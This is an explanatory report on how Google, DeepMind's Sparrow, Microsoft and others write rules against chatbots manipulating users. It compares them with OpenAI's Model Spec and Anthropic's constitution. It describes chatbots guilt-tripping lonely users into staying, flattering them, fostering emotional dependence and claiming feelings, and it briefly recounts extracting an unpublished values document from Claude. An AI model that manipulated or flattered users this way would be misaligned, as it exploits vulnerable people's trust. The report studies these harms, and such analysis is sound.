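# How AI developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic address manipulation by their chatbots

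## What counts as manipulation, and which documents govern a chatbot

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and xAI's Grok) run on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. A developer then trains the model further to behave in some ways and not in others, and has to put the intended behavior in writing. This report uses the term "behavior document" for any text in which a developer sets out how its model should or should not act. Some companies publish these documents and others keep them internal, though a few of the internal ones have leaked.

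Manipulation by chatbots is a concern because they talk to people privately, sometimes every day for months, and can tailor each message to the person's last reply. A developer's behavior document may not cover manipulation of users, however. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules about it, but Google, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers and the makers of companion chatbots (products that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support) mostly have not done so explicitly. They rely instead on rules such as a ban on claiming to be human or a clause forbidding customers to manipulate other people. How much manipulation these rules cover depends on how it is defined, which researchers disagree about.

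### Manipulation and its neighbors

Manipulation, in the sense relevant to these documents, is influencing someone by bypassing their reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses instead of giving them reasons to weigh. Several related ideas are easy to confuse with it, and variations on one example help show the differences. A man is deciding whether to accept a job in another city, and he discusses it with a chatbot whose replies favor going.

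A chatbot might urge a man to take a job in another city. Comparing salaries and rents would be rational persuasion, because he can check the figures and decide that they matter less to him than living near his sister. Telling him that only a coward would stay would be manipulation, because the remark relies on shame rather than on anything about the job. Deception plants a false belief, such as an invented salary. Coercion leaves him no real option of refusing, as it might if a chatbot with access to his email threatened to send in his resignation.

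Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Here he mentions that he is leaning towards going, and the chatbot calls the plan brilliant and doesn't mention the rent. Emotional dependence is a condition of the user rather than an act of the chatbot. He relies on the chatbot for emotional support to a degree that harms him or displaces his human relationships. For example, he stops asking his sister what she thinks because the chatbot is easier company. Manipulation can cause emotional dependence, but so can a chatbot that is just pleasant and available at any hour.

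In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) tried to make these distinctions usable for developers. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but the paper is research, not company policy. They call a model's output manipulative when it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what users do, believe or prefer; it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of users' decisions. Rationally persuasive output may change just as many minds, but it relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They treat deception as one kind of manipulation. Much manipulation involves no deception, because a chatbot can play on someone's emotions without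 giving them a false belief. The definition also covers some sycophancy, because it includes output that reinforces what users already believe.

The definition doesn't mention intention. An influential philosophical account, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, defines manipulation as intentional and covert. That would be hard to apply to chatbots, since nobody has settled whether a language model intends anything. Asking how an output is likely to affect its reader avoids the problem and gives testers something to look for in transcripts. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client's body in the same session.

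Philosophers have not agreed on a definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups the main accounts into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each has trouble with obvious examples. An account based on hidden influence excludes guilt trips, because the target usually knows what is going on, and emotional blackmail need not involve trickery. Shlomo Cohen concludes that the concept has no necessary and sufficient conditions. More practically, Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the specific feature of an influence that makes people suspicious and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. A developer can write rules this way without an agreed definition.

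### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from influence. Outcome harm comes from what a person ends up doing or believing, while process harm comes from the way they were influenced, whatever the result. In their scheme, rational persuasion causes no process harm, but it can cause outcome harm, as when someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal and the child has an allergy nobody knew about. Manipulation always causes process harm, to the person's autonomy or to the integrity of their thinking, and it may also cause outcome harm.

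The distinction matters for behavior documents because companies had mostly written rules about outcomes, such as policies against output that encourages self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues grant that such rules work in clear-cut cases. The rules work less well when, for example, a chatbot persuades people to count calories, which may bring one user to a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. A rule about process can be applied without predicting who will come to harm, by checking whether the reply offers reasons or exploits a weakness. El-Sayed and colleagues also argue, reasonably but without measuring the effect, that process harms tend to cause bad outcomes anyway, because people choose worse when something has interfered with their choosing.

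### The farewell case

A lonely adult who has spent the evening talking with a chatbot says goodnight, and the chatbot replies that it will be sad and asks them to stay. A study of how companion apps respond to goodbyes found replies much like this one in real products. This example is a good test for a behavior document because many sensible-looking rules don't cover it.

A rule against false information does not cover a chatbot's reply that it is sad the user is leaving and wants them to stay, since the reply makes no false claim about the world, except possibly the claim to be sad. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot have emotions, so displaying them risks deceiving the user. Someone less certain about machine minds would have to call the claim unverified. A rule against harmful outcomes probably does not cover the reply either, because another twenty minutes of conversation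 harms hardly anyone. The user may even welcome the reply, perhaps because they are lonely.

A human friend who says the same thing is usually doing nothing wrong. Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation is not typically bad, because so much of what smooths social life involves it. But the friend's sadness is real, and one can weigh it against a night's sleep. If the chatbot has no sadness, its plea influences the user as a reason would, but doesn't give the user an actual reason.

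El-Sayed and colleagues list expressions of emotional dependence on the user under trust and rapport, and simulated feeling under anthropomorphism (the impression of human traits in something that is not human). They rank both mechanisms in the middle by risk of harm. They class guilt appeals as manipulative strategies, which they rank near the top alongside deception. The same farewell reply could therefore fall in the middle or near the top, depending on whether one reads it as warmth or as guilt. They describe the ranking as inexact and invite challenges to it. However, they cite research in which anticipated guilt made people more likely to comply, and other research in which human-like appeals worked especially well on people seeking social connection, a description that fits the lonely adult fairly closely.

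On the usual view in philosophy, the fact that a user likes a reply does little to excuse manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds few if any defenders of the idea that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. If that idea were widely accepted, the long argument over well-meant "nudges" would make no sense. Consent is a better defense, since people do agree to be persuaded when they hire a coach or join a weight-loss program. But those customers chose the goal they are pushed toward, whereas the lonely adult's stated goal was to go to bed.

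### The documents and their audiences

A rule that might reach this case can sit in any of several kinds of text, and only some of them address the chatbot.

| Kind of document | Audience | What it shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Training rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution | The model, and human readers | Training |
| Public output guidelines | Users and the public | Training or deployment, if the developer trains or tests against them |
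| Internal content standards | Staff and contractors who train and review the model | Training and deployment |
| System prompts, which precede the user's messages | The model, within one product | Deployment |
| Acceptable-use policies | Customers | Mainly liability: grounds for closing an account |
| Frontier safety frameworks, which cover severe risks from the most capable models | The developer itself | Deployment: safeguards and decisions about release |
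| State rules | Companies | Liability, and through it the rest |

It matters whom a document addresses. An acceptable-use policy that forbids customers to manipulate people doesn't cover the farewell reply, because there the chatbot is manipulating the customer. A frontier safety framework might not cover it either, because these frameworks address severe risks and a single farewell reply is not one.

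Even training rules are written partly for people. Most of the Model Spec consists of instructions to the model, but OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) identifies the Spec's primary audience as humans, namely employees, users, outside developers, researchers and policymakers. System prompts are the quickest to change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company used one in January 2026 to make the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, a ChatGPT model, more conversational. A developer can therefore make a chatbot warmer overnight without changing its training rules.

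In its Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks conflicting instructions by five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. A company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's model writes developer-level instructions. These can override a guideline or a user-level default but never a root-level rule, so the level of a rule against manipulation matters about as much as its wording.

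The draft of the European Union's AI Act that El-Sayed and colleagues quote would ban purposefully manipulative techniques only where they materially distort behavior and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban therefore depends on both process and outcome, and a chatbot's single plea for a user to stay would be unlikely to meet the outcome condition. The EU has since adopted the act.

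This report compares other developers' rules with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for Claude, and its standard of honesty requires Claude to be non-manipulative as well as non-deceptive. OpenAI's rules are more scattered. In the overview of the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation, but this is a company commitment and not an instruction to the model. Rules about how the model itself behaves towards users come later in the Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarized one of them as avoiding steering users with an agenda. Another, "Respect real-world ties", was added at root level in October 2025. OpenAI describes it as discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional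 reliance on the assistant, and its examples include loneliness. It applies more directly to the farewell case than a general ban on manipulation would. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, including human agency and care. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions new guidance on human agency but does not mention manipulation, so the 2025 wording is a dated benchmark.

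### Four grades, and the meaning of silence

The documents fall into four grades. An explicit conduct rule tells the model not to manipulate the person it is talking to, using that word or an unmistakable equivalent. An indirect rule forbids a usual means of manipulation, such as claiming to be human, without naming manipulation itself. Silence means that a document has neither kind of rule; a document that only forbids customers to manipulate others counts as silent. Permission is a statement that some manipulative or attachment-forming behavior is acceptable, or an instruction to perform it.

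In the farewell case, an explicit rule against manipulation forbids the reply if it counts as manipulation, which is open to argument. An indirect rule against claiming feelings would remove the chatbot's expression of sadness but not its request that the user stay. A system prompt telling the chatbot to play a character who hates goodbyes permits the reply and would tend to produce it.

These grades describe written rules, not how chatbots behave. A developer can have a good rule and a badly behaved model, or the reverse. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, which it usually writes to describe behavior up to three months ahead.

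A grade of silence does not show that a developer has no rule, since it may have one it has not published. OpenAI says that the Spec does not record every internal policy distinction, and a leak showed that Meta kept unpublished standards. Anthropic's constitution was also unpublished at first. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values in late 2025, after which Askell confirmed that Anthropic used it in training. Anthropic published the full constitution in January 2026. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that the published text gives little context on how it is used in training, and that its section on Anthropic's more specific guidelines is brief and abstract.

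The lack of a written rule against manipulation also doesn't show that a chatbot manipulates anyone. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* favors broad principles, arguing that models need to generalize to situations no rule anticipated. A model with good general training might wish the lonely adult goodnight and stop there, even without a rule about farewells, but one would have to test it to find out.

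If a document doesn't mention manipulation, an outsider can infer that the developer has made no promise about it there. A user who gets the farewell reply then can't cite the document to call it a fault, and a researcher has no stated standard to test the model against. Anthropic concedes that specific rules can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable, and a document with no rule on manipulation lacks those advantages. How much the omission matters depends on the document's purpose. OpenAI intends the Spec as a complete list of the high-level policies that matter for evaluation, so an omission there would be significant. A page of general guidelines isn't presented as complete, so an omission from it is weaker evidence. An omission from a system prompt is weaker still, because the developer may have dealt with manipulation in training.

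## Rules against claiming humanity, feelings or a relationship

A chatbot that isn't allowed to claim to be human, to have feelings or to be the user's friend has fewer ways to exploit a lonely person's sympathy, even if none of its rules is explicitly about manipulation. In 2022, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) wrote an early set of such rules for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot.

Sparrow answered questions in conversation and could search Google for evidence to support its answers. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) introduced it as "a research model and proof of concept", and the company did not release it. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who worked on Sparrow, explained in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot* that the team thought it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Sparrow's rules therefore never applied to a product, though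 Google later gave teenagers on Gemini some similar protections. The rules are still useful to study because DeepMind published them with a detailed account of how it trained a model to follow them.

### Four rules about self-presentation

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), by Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, the Sparrow team listed short rules in ordinary English. Many of them dealt with threats, insults, stereotypes, medical advice and the like. Four dealt with how Sparrow presented itself:

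- Do not pretend to have a body.
- Do not build a relationship with the user.
- Do not claim to have preferences or feelings.
- Do not pretend to have a human identity or life history.

Sparrow had no body or childhood, so claiming either would have been false, and a general rule about honesty would have covered it. A claim to have feelings is harder to check. The rule about relationships forbids a pattern of behavior, so a chatbot could break it without saying anything false, for example by asking every evening how the user's mother is doing.

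Glaese and colleagues justified the four rules briefly: people who take a chatbot to be human-like may rely on it too much or use it unsafely. For instance, someone might follow a chatbot's advice about a dose because they feel it understands them as a family doctor would. This reasoning came from Weidinger and colleagues (2021), whose *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* described harms from users "overly trusting the language model, or treating it as human-like". They also warned that conversational systems could create new ways to exploit users' trust to obtain private information, which is much closer to manipulation. But the Sparrow team gave overreliance and unsafe use as its reasons, so any protection against manipulation was a side effect.

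### How DeepMind enforced the rules

DeepMind built Sparrow from Chinchilla, its existing large language model. It paid people to talk to the model and assigned each person one rule to make it break. A rater with the rule about feelings might ask the model whether it ever got lonely, and press the point if it dodged. The rater then judged whether the model had broken the rule. It is much easier to judge whether a chatbot claimed to have feelings than whether it was harmful, and Glaese and colleagues report that asking about each rule separately gave them more targeted judgments.

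DeepMind used these judgments to train a "rule model", which estimates whether a chatbot has broken a given rule in a conversation. Raters also picked the answer they liked best from several answers to the same question, and DeepMind trained a preference model on those choices.

One was reranking, in which Sparrow drafted eight replies and the system chose among them using the two models' scores. This changes which reply the user sees but not the chatbot itself.

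The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. DeepMind collected a large number of unfinished conversations. Some came from a dataset of questions and some from raters, including raters who had tried to break the rules. A language model wrote further hostile questions, and Sparrow added more material by talking to itself. Sparrow then wrote the next statement in each conversation and received a reward for it. Glaese and colleagues state the aim of the training as

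$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim D,\ s\sim\pi}\,[R(s\mid c)]$$

Here *c* is an unfinished conversation from the collection *D*, *s* is the next statement, *π* is the chatbot's way of choosing statements, and *R* is the reward. Training adjusts *π* to maximize the average reward across the collection. The reward for each of Sparrow's replies was the preference model's score plus the reply's average score across all the rules, with further rewards for being valid and concise.

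Breaking a rule in training only lowered a reply's score, although the rules were worded as prohibitions. Because the rule score was an average, a reply that broke only the rule about feelings was penalized less than one that broke several rules. Strong approval from people could also offset part of the penalty.

### What the training achieved

After training, raters who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind reports that its original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. The 8% covers all the rules that raters tested, including those about insults and legal advice. Because the raters were seeking violations, it doesn't show how often Sparrow would have broken a rule in ordinary use.

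Rewarding Sparrow only for replies that people preferred made it more popular but also made it break more rules. Adding the rule scores and the hostile conversations to its training reduced violations, and raters still preferred the result to the original model. Glaese and colleagues note that many of the people who chose between replies had never done the rule-breaking task and may have picked replies that broke rules without realizing it. A company that trains a chatbot mostly on what users like would probably also see more rule-breaking.

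In the data DeepMind collected for training, models broke the four rules about self-presentation more often than any others, at rates from 28% to 41%. Those conversations came from many different models, so the figures don't describe the finished Sparrow, whose rate for each rule appears only in a chart. Glaese and colleagues report that their methods helped with a majority of the rules. They name five exceptions (stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice), none of which is about self-presentation. It seems likely that training helped with these four rules, but it's hard to say how much.

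The high starting rates aren't surprising, because language models learn from text written by people, who have bodies, feelings and childhoods. If a user asks a model about its childhood, the most plausible continuation is often a description of a childhood.

### From human-like claims to manipulation

Glaese and colleagues didn't present their rules as a defense against manipulation, but one can make an argument for using them that way:

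1. When a chatbot makes human-like claims, people trust it more and become more attached to it.
2. A chatbot, or the company that runs it, can exploit that trust and attachment.
3. Forbidding the claims therefore limits manipulation.

The conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that much of the trust and attachment comes from the claims. If people would become just as attached to a friendly chatbot that never claimed to feel anything, forbidding the claims would achieve little.

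In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, measured how often chatbots behave in human-like ways and tested whether this changes how people see the chatbots. They tracked 14 behaviors in four categories, which line up closely with Sparrow's rules.

| Sparrow's rule | Closest category in Ibrahim and colleagues | Invented reply that breaks the rule |
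|---|---|---|
| No pretending to have a body | Physical embodiment claims | "My feet hurt after all that walking." |
| No building a relationship | Relationship-building | "You and I have something special." |
| No claiming preferences or feelings | Expressions of internal states | "I will be sad when you go." |
| No human identity or life history | Personhood claims | "I was shy at school too." |

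The match isn't perfect. Ibrahim and colleagues count the word "I" as a personhood behavior, for example, and they describe it as relatively innocuous.

To get enough conversations, the researchers had a language model play the user. It opened with questions meant to draw out human-like replies, in scenarios about friendship, life coaching, career development or general planning. Each chatbot had 960 conversations of five turns each. Three other language models then checked the chatbot's messages for every behavior except first-person pronouns, which could simply be counted. A behavior counted as present if at least two of the three models found it. In a sample exchange, a user who gets anxious at parties asks how the chatbot deals with uncomfortable situations. The chatbot replies that it takes deep breaths and steps outside for a few minutes if things get overwhelming.

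Ibrahim and colleagues tested four chatbots, all 2024 models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Relationship-building was the most common category of human-like behavior for all four. Only first-person pronouns and validation of the user appeared in more than half of every chatbot's messages. Human-like behavior was most frequent in conversations about friendship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers' training may discourage claims about having a family or a childhood while encouraging friendliness. If so, these developers in effect kept Sparrow's rule about human identity but dropped its rule about relationships.

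For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a developer that tests only single replies would miss many of them. Human-like behavior was also more likely in a message if the previous one contained it, especially for claims about bodies and inner states. Stopping an early claim might therefore prevent later ones. But some topics invite this kind of talk, which could also explain the pattern, and the analysis can't separate the two explanations.

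Ibrahim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,101 adults. Each person talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers had instructed one version to behave in human-like ways often and the other to do so rarely. In a survey, people who talked to the more human-like version rated its human-likeness 4 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the other version. They were also more likely to describe the chatbot in language that fits a person.

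This is good evidence that human-like behavior makes people see a chatbot as more human, but the experiment didn't measure trust, attachment or manipulation. The more human-like version also showed more behaviors in all four categories at once, so a developer can't tell from the results whether to forbid claims about feelings, friendliness or both.

Ibrahim and colleagues rely on other researchers' work for the claim that seeing a chatbot as human-like leads people to trust it. They cite Cohn and colleagues (2024) for the finding that people may think human-like systems are more accurate, and earlier studies on unrealistic emotional attachments. They also cite Rathi and colleagues (2025) on the risk that a chatbot's expressions of doubt or confidence lead people to rely on it too much, and Phang and colleagues (2025) on the risk that expressions of empathy and attachment encourage dependence.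 These studies support the first premise, but they cover several different behaviors, and a developer would want to know which has the largest effect.

Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind asked raters how trustworthy they found the AI after ordinary conversations in which nobody was trying to break a rule. Raters found Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy in 69% of conversations, compared with 54% for a version of the original model that never searched for evidence. The chatbot trained not to make human-like claims therefore got more trust, but it also showed its evidence, which may well explain the difference. The comparison shows that people can come to trust a chatbot for reasons these rules don't address, though it doesn't refute the first premise.

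The premise about exploitation is plausible because people often exploit one another's trust and affection, but much of the writing on chatbots argues for it without measuring it. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) finds that authors repeatedly describe how simulated empathy and care could lead users to disclose more, depend more on the chatbot and be less vigilant. There is also some research on behavior, including the work El-Sayed and colleagues cited on people seeking social connection. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2023 study of artificial emotions in charity collection as evidence that seeing a system as human-like can affect what people do.

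The claim that these rules reduce manipulation is the least tested part of the argument. Glaese and colleagues measured whether Sparrow broke its rules, and Ibrahim and colleagues measured how human-like chatbots seemed. Neither team compared how much a chatbot manipulated people with and without such rules. It's reasonable to expect some reduction, since the rules remove appeals that probably work on some people, but we can't estimate its size from these studies.

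### Suleyman's case for similar limits

Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Microsoft AI, which makes the Copilot chatbot, argued for similar limits for a different reason. *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (Suleyman, 2025) describes a system that has all the outward signs of consciousness but, he assumes, is not conscious. He says such a system would need fluent language, an empathetic personality, long memory, claims of subjective experience, a sense of self, apparent motivations of its own, the ability to set goals and plan, and considerable autonomy. He thinks developers could build one with existing technology and some that will mature within two or three years.

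His central worry is that many people will believe in the illusion and campaign for AI rights, AI citizenship and the welfare of models. He calls this "a dangerous turn in AI progress". Manipulation is a smaller part of his argument, though he expects these beliefs to make people more dependent and to prey on their psychological vulnerabilities.

His position, which he sums up as "Personality without personhood," is still close to Sparrow's rules. He wants AI that always presents itself as AI and doesn't claim to have experiences, feelings or emotions such as shame, guilt or jealousy. It should not arouse people's empathy by claiming to suffer. He also suggests that developers build in moments that break the illusion and remind users of the system's limits, and that the law might require this. But he doesn't follow Sparrow on relationships, since he wants to build a supportive AI companion.

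Suleyman holds that seemingly conscious AI will exist only if someone deliberately engineers it. That may be true of the full combination he describes, but models can make individual human-like claims without being engineered to. DeepMind's raters got models to make such claims in more than a quarter of attempts, so a developer that wants to avoid them has to train against them.

Suleyman argues for rules in the essay but doesn't set any. He published it on his personal blog and called it highly speculative. He wrote that his team at Microsoft was working on "firm guardrails" for the personality of an AI, but he didn't give their wording.

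### Manipulation without human-like claims

One objection to these rules is that a chatbot can manipulate people without pretending to be anything it isn't. A chatbot that tells a man only a coward would turn down a job in another city has not claimed to have a body, feelings, a life history or a friendship with him. It could even remind him first that it is a computer program.

Manipulation can also develop through replies that are each unobjectionable. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes reported cases of harm in which the individual outputs were "fluent, warm, and locally appropriate" and the damage came from the effect of a long sequence of them on the user's beliefs and attachments. Sparrow's rule against building a relationship comes closest to covering this, but it is also the hardest of the four to apply, because a rater who reads one short conversation may see only a polite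 question about someone's mother.

Defenders of these rules can reply that each rule only has to block one route to manipulation, since a developer can add other rules for other routes. Irving told VentureBeat that he expected a future version of Sparrow to have many more rules, with general ones at the top and "a lot of detail about particular cases" underneath. This reply is fair if a developer does add the other rules, but not if it forbids claims of humanity and assumes it has dealt with manipulation.

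### Denying feelings that nobody can check

Another objection concerns honesty. When a user asked Sparrow whether it would go to space, it gave the undisputed answer that it was a computer program and couldn't go anywhere. But the prompt in the Sparrow paper also has the chatbot flatly deny that it feels emotions, a question philosophers and scientists haven't settled.

Suleyman faces the same difficulty. He suggests that a chatbot might say, "As an AI model I don't have consciousness", but he admits that definitively rebutting claims of AI consciousness will be very hard, because nobody can observe consciousness directly and the science of detecting it in machines is at an early stage. He also writes that there is no evidence that present systems are conscious and that there are strong arguments that they are not. It is consistent to think that AI consciousness is very unlikely and that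 nobody can disprove it, but a chatbot that flatly says it has no feelings doesn't tell users that nobody can prove this.

The rule forbids a chatbot from claiming to have feelings but doesn't require it to deny having them. The chatbot could change the subject or say that the question is unsettled. But a lonely user may take "nobody knows whether I have feelings" as a hint that it does, and could become more attached than after a plain "no." A better reply might be that the chatbot is an AI and that there is no good evidence that it feels anything. By Suleyman's account this is accurate, and it gives the user little reason to feel guilty about leaving. Someone who thinks the evidence is more mixed would want weaker wording.

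### Warmth that users want

Rules of this kind might take away a warmth that many users like in chatbots. Suleyman cites a Harvard Business Review survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which companionship and therapy was the most common use. According to the scoping review, defenders of human-like design argue that it can offer relief, make people more open to care and provide support when they need it. They also say that it builds trust. A manipulator can exploit that trust, so whether it benefits users depends partly on what the chatbot does with it.

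A chatbot could keep much of this warmth under a ban on claiming feelings. For example, it could still say "That sounds like a miserable week," which is kind but doesn't imply that the chatbot has an inner life. The ban on building a relationship would take away more, because some people want a relationship with a chatbot. A question-answering system like Sparrow could follow such a rule without losing much, but a companion chatbot would lose most of its purpose. Suleyman's position is easier for a company to adopt because it allows a supportive companion that doesn't claim to have experiences. Unfortunately, it doesn't address relationship-building, which Ibrahim and colleagues found to be the most common human-like behavior.

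And as with the farewell reply, a user's liking for warmth doesn't excuse a chatbot that uses it to keep them up.

### The farewell under Sparrow's rules

In the farewell case, "I will be sad" clearly breaks Sparrow's rule against claiming feelings, and it is the kind of appeal to empathy Suleyman wants to rule out.

A chatbot that says "Stay a little longer" may break none of the four rules. The sentence mentions no body or human past. A strict rater might say that it implies a preference, but a request isn't quite a claim to have one, and the chatbot could avoid the problem by saying "You haven't told me how the interview went" instead. Raters could easily disagree about whether the request helps to build a relationship, which depends on what came before. Some laws now require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but that would help even less, because the lonely adult already knows.

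Removing the sadness probably still helps, because the user has less reason to feel guilty and a bare request is easier to refuse. But the chatbot would still be pressing the user to keep talking after they had decided to stop. To prevent that, a developer would need a rule against pressing users to stay, such as one requiring the chatbot to say goodbye when the user does.

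## What Google's guidelines for Gemini list, and what they leave out

Google's published guidelines for Gemini, its chatbot for the general public, contain nothing like the rules about feelings and relationships that its own laboratory wrote for Sparrow. Google released the guidelines on 25 July 2024 with a statement of how it wanted the app to behave. According to Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024), the release followed several incidents in which Google's AI summaries advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. The company was under pressure over harmful and ridiculous content, which may partly explain why the guidelines deal almost entirely with content.

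### Six kinds of output

Google says in its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* that its goal is for Gemini to be as helpful as possible while avoiding outputs that could cause real-world harm or offense. It lists six types of output that it aspires to have Gemini avoid. The table compares each type with the farewell case.

| Category | What Gemini should avoid | Why the farewell reply passes |
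|---|---|---|
| Threats to child safety | Output that exploits or sexualizes children | The user is an adult, and nothing in the reply is sexual |
| Dangerous activities | Encouraging or enabling dangerous acts, such as instructions for suicide, buying illegal drugs or building weapons | Staying up to chat isn't dangerous for most people |
| Violence and gore | Shocking or gratuitous violence, real or fictional, including violence against animals | It contains no violence |
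| Harmful factual inaccuracies | False statements that could do significant harm to health, safety or finances, such as bad medical information or a false disaster alert | The only doubtful claim is that the chatbot will be sad, and believing it is unlikely to do significant harm |
| Harassment, incitement and discrimination | Incitement to violence, malicious attacks, bullying, threats and dehumanizing statements | A plea isn't an attack or a threat |
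| Sexually explicit material | Pornography, explicit sexual acts and depictions of sexual violence | It mentions nothing sexual |

No category in Google's guidelines covers a chatbot that says "I'll be sad" when a user wants to leave. A much nastier reply, such as "Go, then, nobody else will ever want to talk to you", might count as bullying, but the milder one could easily work better at keeping a kind person in the conversation.

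Google promised to update the guidelines as it learned how people use the app. But the copies from May and August 2026 have the same six categories, with the same examples, as the copy from September 2024. The newer copies differ in spelling, capitalization and a few wordings. None of the three mentions manipulation or emotional dependence.

Google also has safety policies for the underlying models, which other companies can build into their own products. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also lists six, but divides them differently. Hate speech and harassment are separate items, violence and gore has no item of its own, and the item on inaccuracy covers only medical advice that contradicts the scientific or medical consensus. The model card doesn't list manipulation either. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reports that Google kept its safety policies for the model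 it announced in September 2026.

### Why a list of outputs misses manipulation

Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated on the day the guidelines came out, explains how Google applies them. Google uses the guidelines in training, and then again each time a user writes something:

1. Gemini drafts several versions of a reply.
2. A safety check compares each draft with the guidelines and filters out harmful or offensive ones.
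3. The system ranks the remaining drafts by quality and shows the user the best.

Google may have changed the details since 2024. A check of this kind suits the six categories well, because a reviewer can usually tell what is wrong with a reply, such as instructions for building a weapon, by reading it. Context still matters somewhat, and Google says it considers educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses.

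Manipulation is much harder to find this way. The polite question about a user's mother, which could slip past Sparrow's rule on relationships, would also pass all six categories. "How is your mother's hip?" is considerate when the user has just mentioned visiting her. Right after the user has said goodnight, it is a way to keep them talking, and if the chatbot asks after every goodnight for a month, something has gone wrong with it. Whether the question is manipulative depends on when the chatbot asks it, how often, and for what purpose (or, if one doubts that a chatbot has purposes, on what the training rewarded).

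The last step of the process could even favor replies that ask a user to stay. Google says it trains Gemini on people's ratings, so the model tends to produce the replies people most prefer. DeepMind had already found with its chatbot Sparrow that rewarding only preferred replies led to more rule-breaking. A lonely user may well prefer a reply that asks them to stay, and if the safety check finds nothing wrong with it, nothing else in the published process discourages it.

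Some evidence suggests that the risks grow over long conversations. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, from an organization that rates technology for families, describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in which safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer and more like those of real teenagers. The testers also noticed that the chatbots ended replies with follow-up questions, which encouraged users to keep talking instead of turning to a person for care. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) associates emotional dependence, delusional spirals and suicide especially with prolonged use. Neither source isolates manipulation, and people already in difficulty may simply talk to chatbots for longer. Still, Google DeepMind names possible degradation over many turns as one of the two main risks of Gemini 3 Pro. The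 automated safety results in the document that names this risk cover compliance with the content policies, the tone of refusals and needless refusals, so a chatbot that discouraged users from leaving could score well on all of them.

The list is also written as if the danger starts with the user. Most categories cover things a user might ask for, such as a recipe for a drug or a pornographic story, which Gemini should decline or answer more cautiously. Google gives the example of the Tide Pod challenge, in which people bite into laundry detergent capsules. Gemini should explain what the challenge is but not how to do it. But the person saying goodnight didn't ask for the chatbot's plea, so there is no request to refuse.

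Google's list of fairly concrete outputs is easier to train on, and easier for outsiders to check, than a broad ban on manipulation would be. A broad ban might also produce many of what Google calls "false positives", where Gemini refuses a reasonable request. Gemini might refuse to comfort someone, or to write an advertisement or a moving speech, because all of these work partly on the emotions. These are good reasons not to filter replies with a vague rule, but a rule about process can be quite specific. Requiring Gemini to return a goodbye, for example, would hardly ever cause a refusal.

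Anthropic's constitution has a broader rule of this kind. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes a panel where Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, read out the constitution's line that Claude should avoid being sycophantic or "trying to foster excessive engagement". The line would apply to the question about the mother's hip because it covers what the chatbot is trying to do, whatever the topic. Its drawback is that people will disagree about how much engagement is excessive. Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, also told the audience that Claude does not follow the constitution 100 percent of the time.

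### The nearest case the list would catch

The category closest to manipulation is harmful factual inaccuracies. Google DeepMind (2026) contrasts two AI models that influence a decision about healthcare. One gives the person facts that help them choose well, while the other uses fear to press them into an ill-informed choice that damages their health. Google DeepMind calls the second harmful manipulation.

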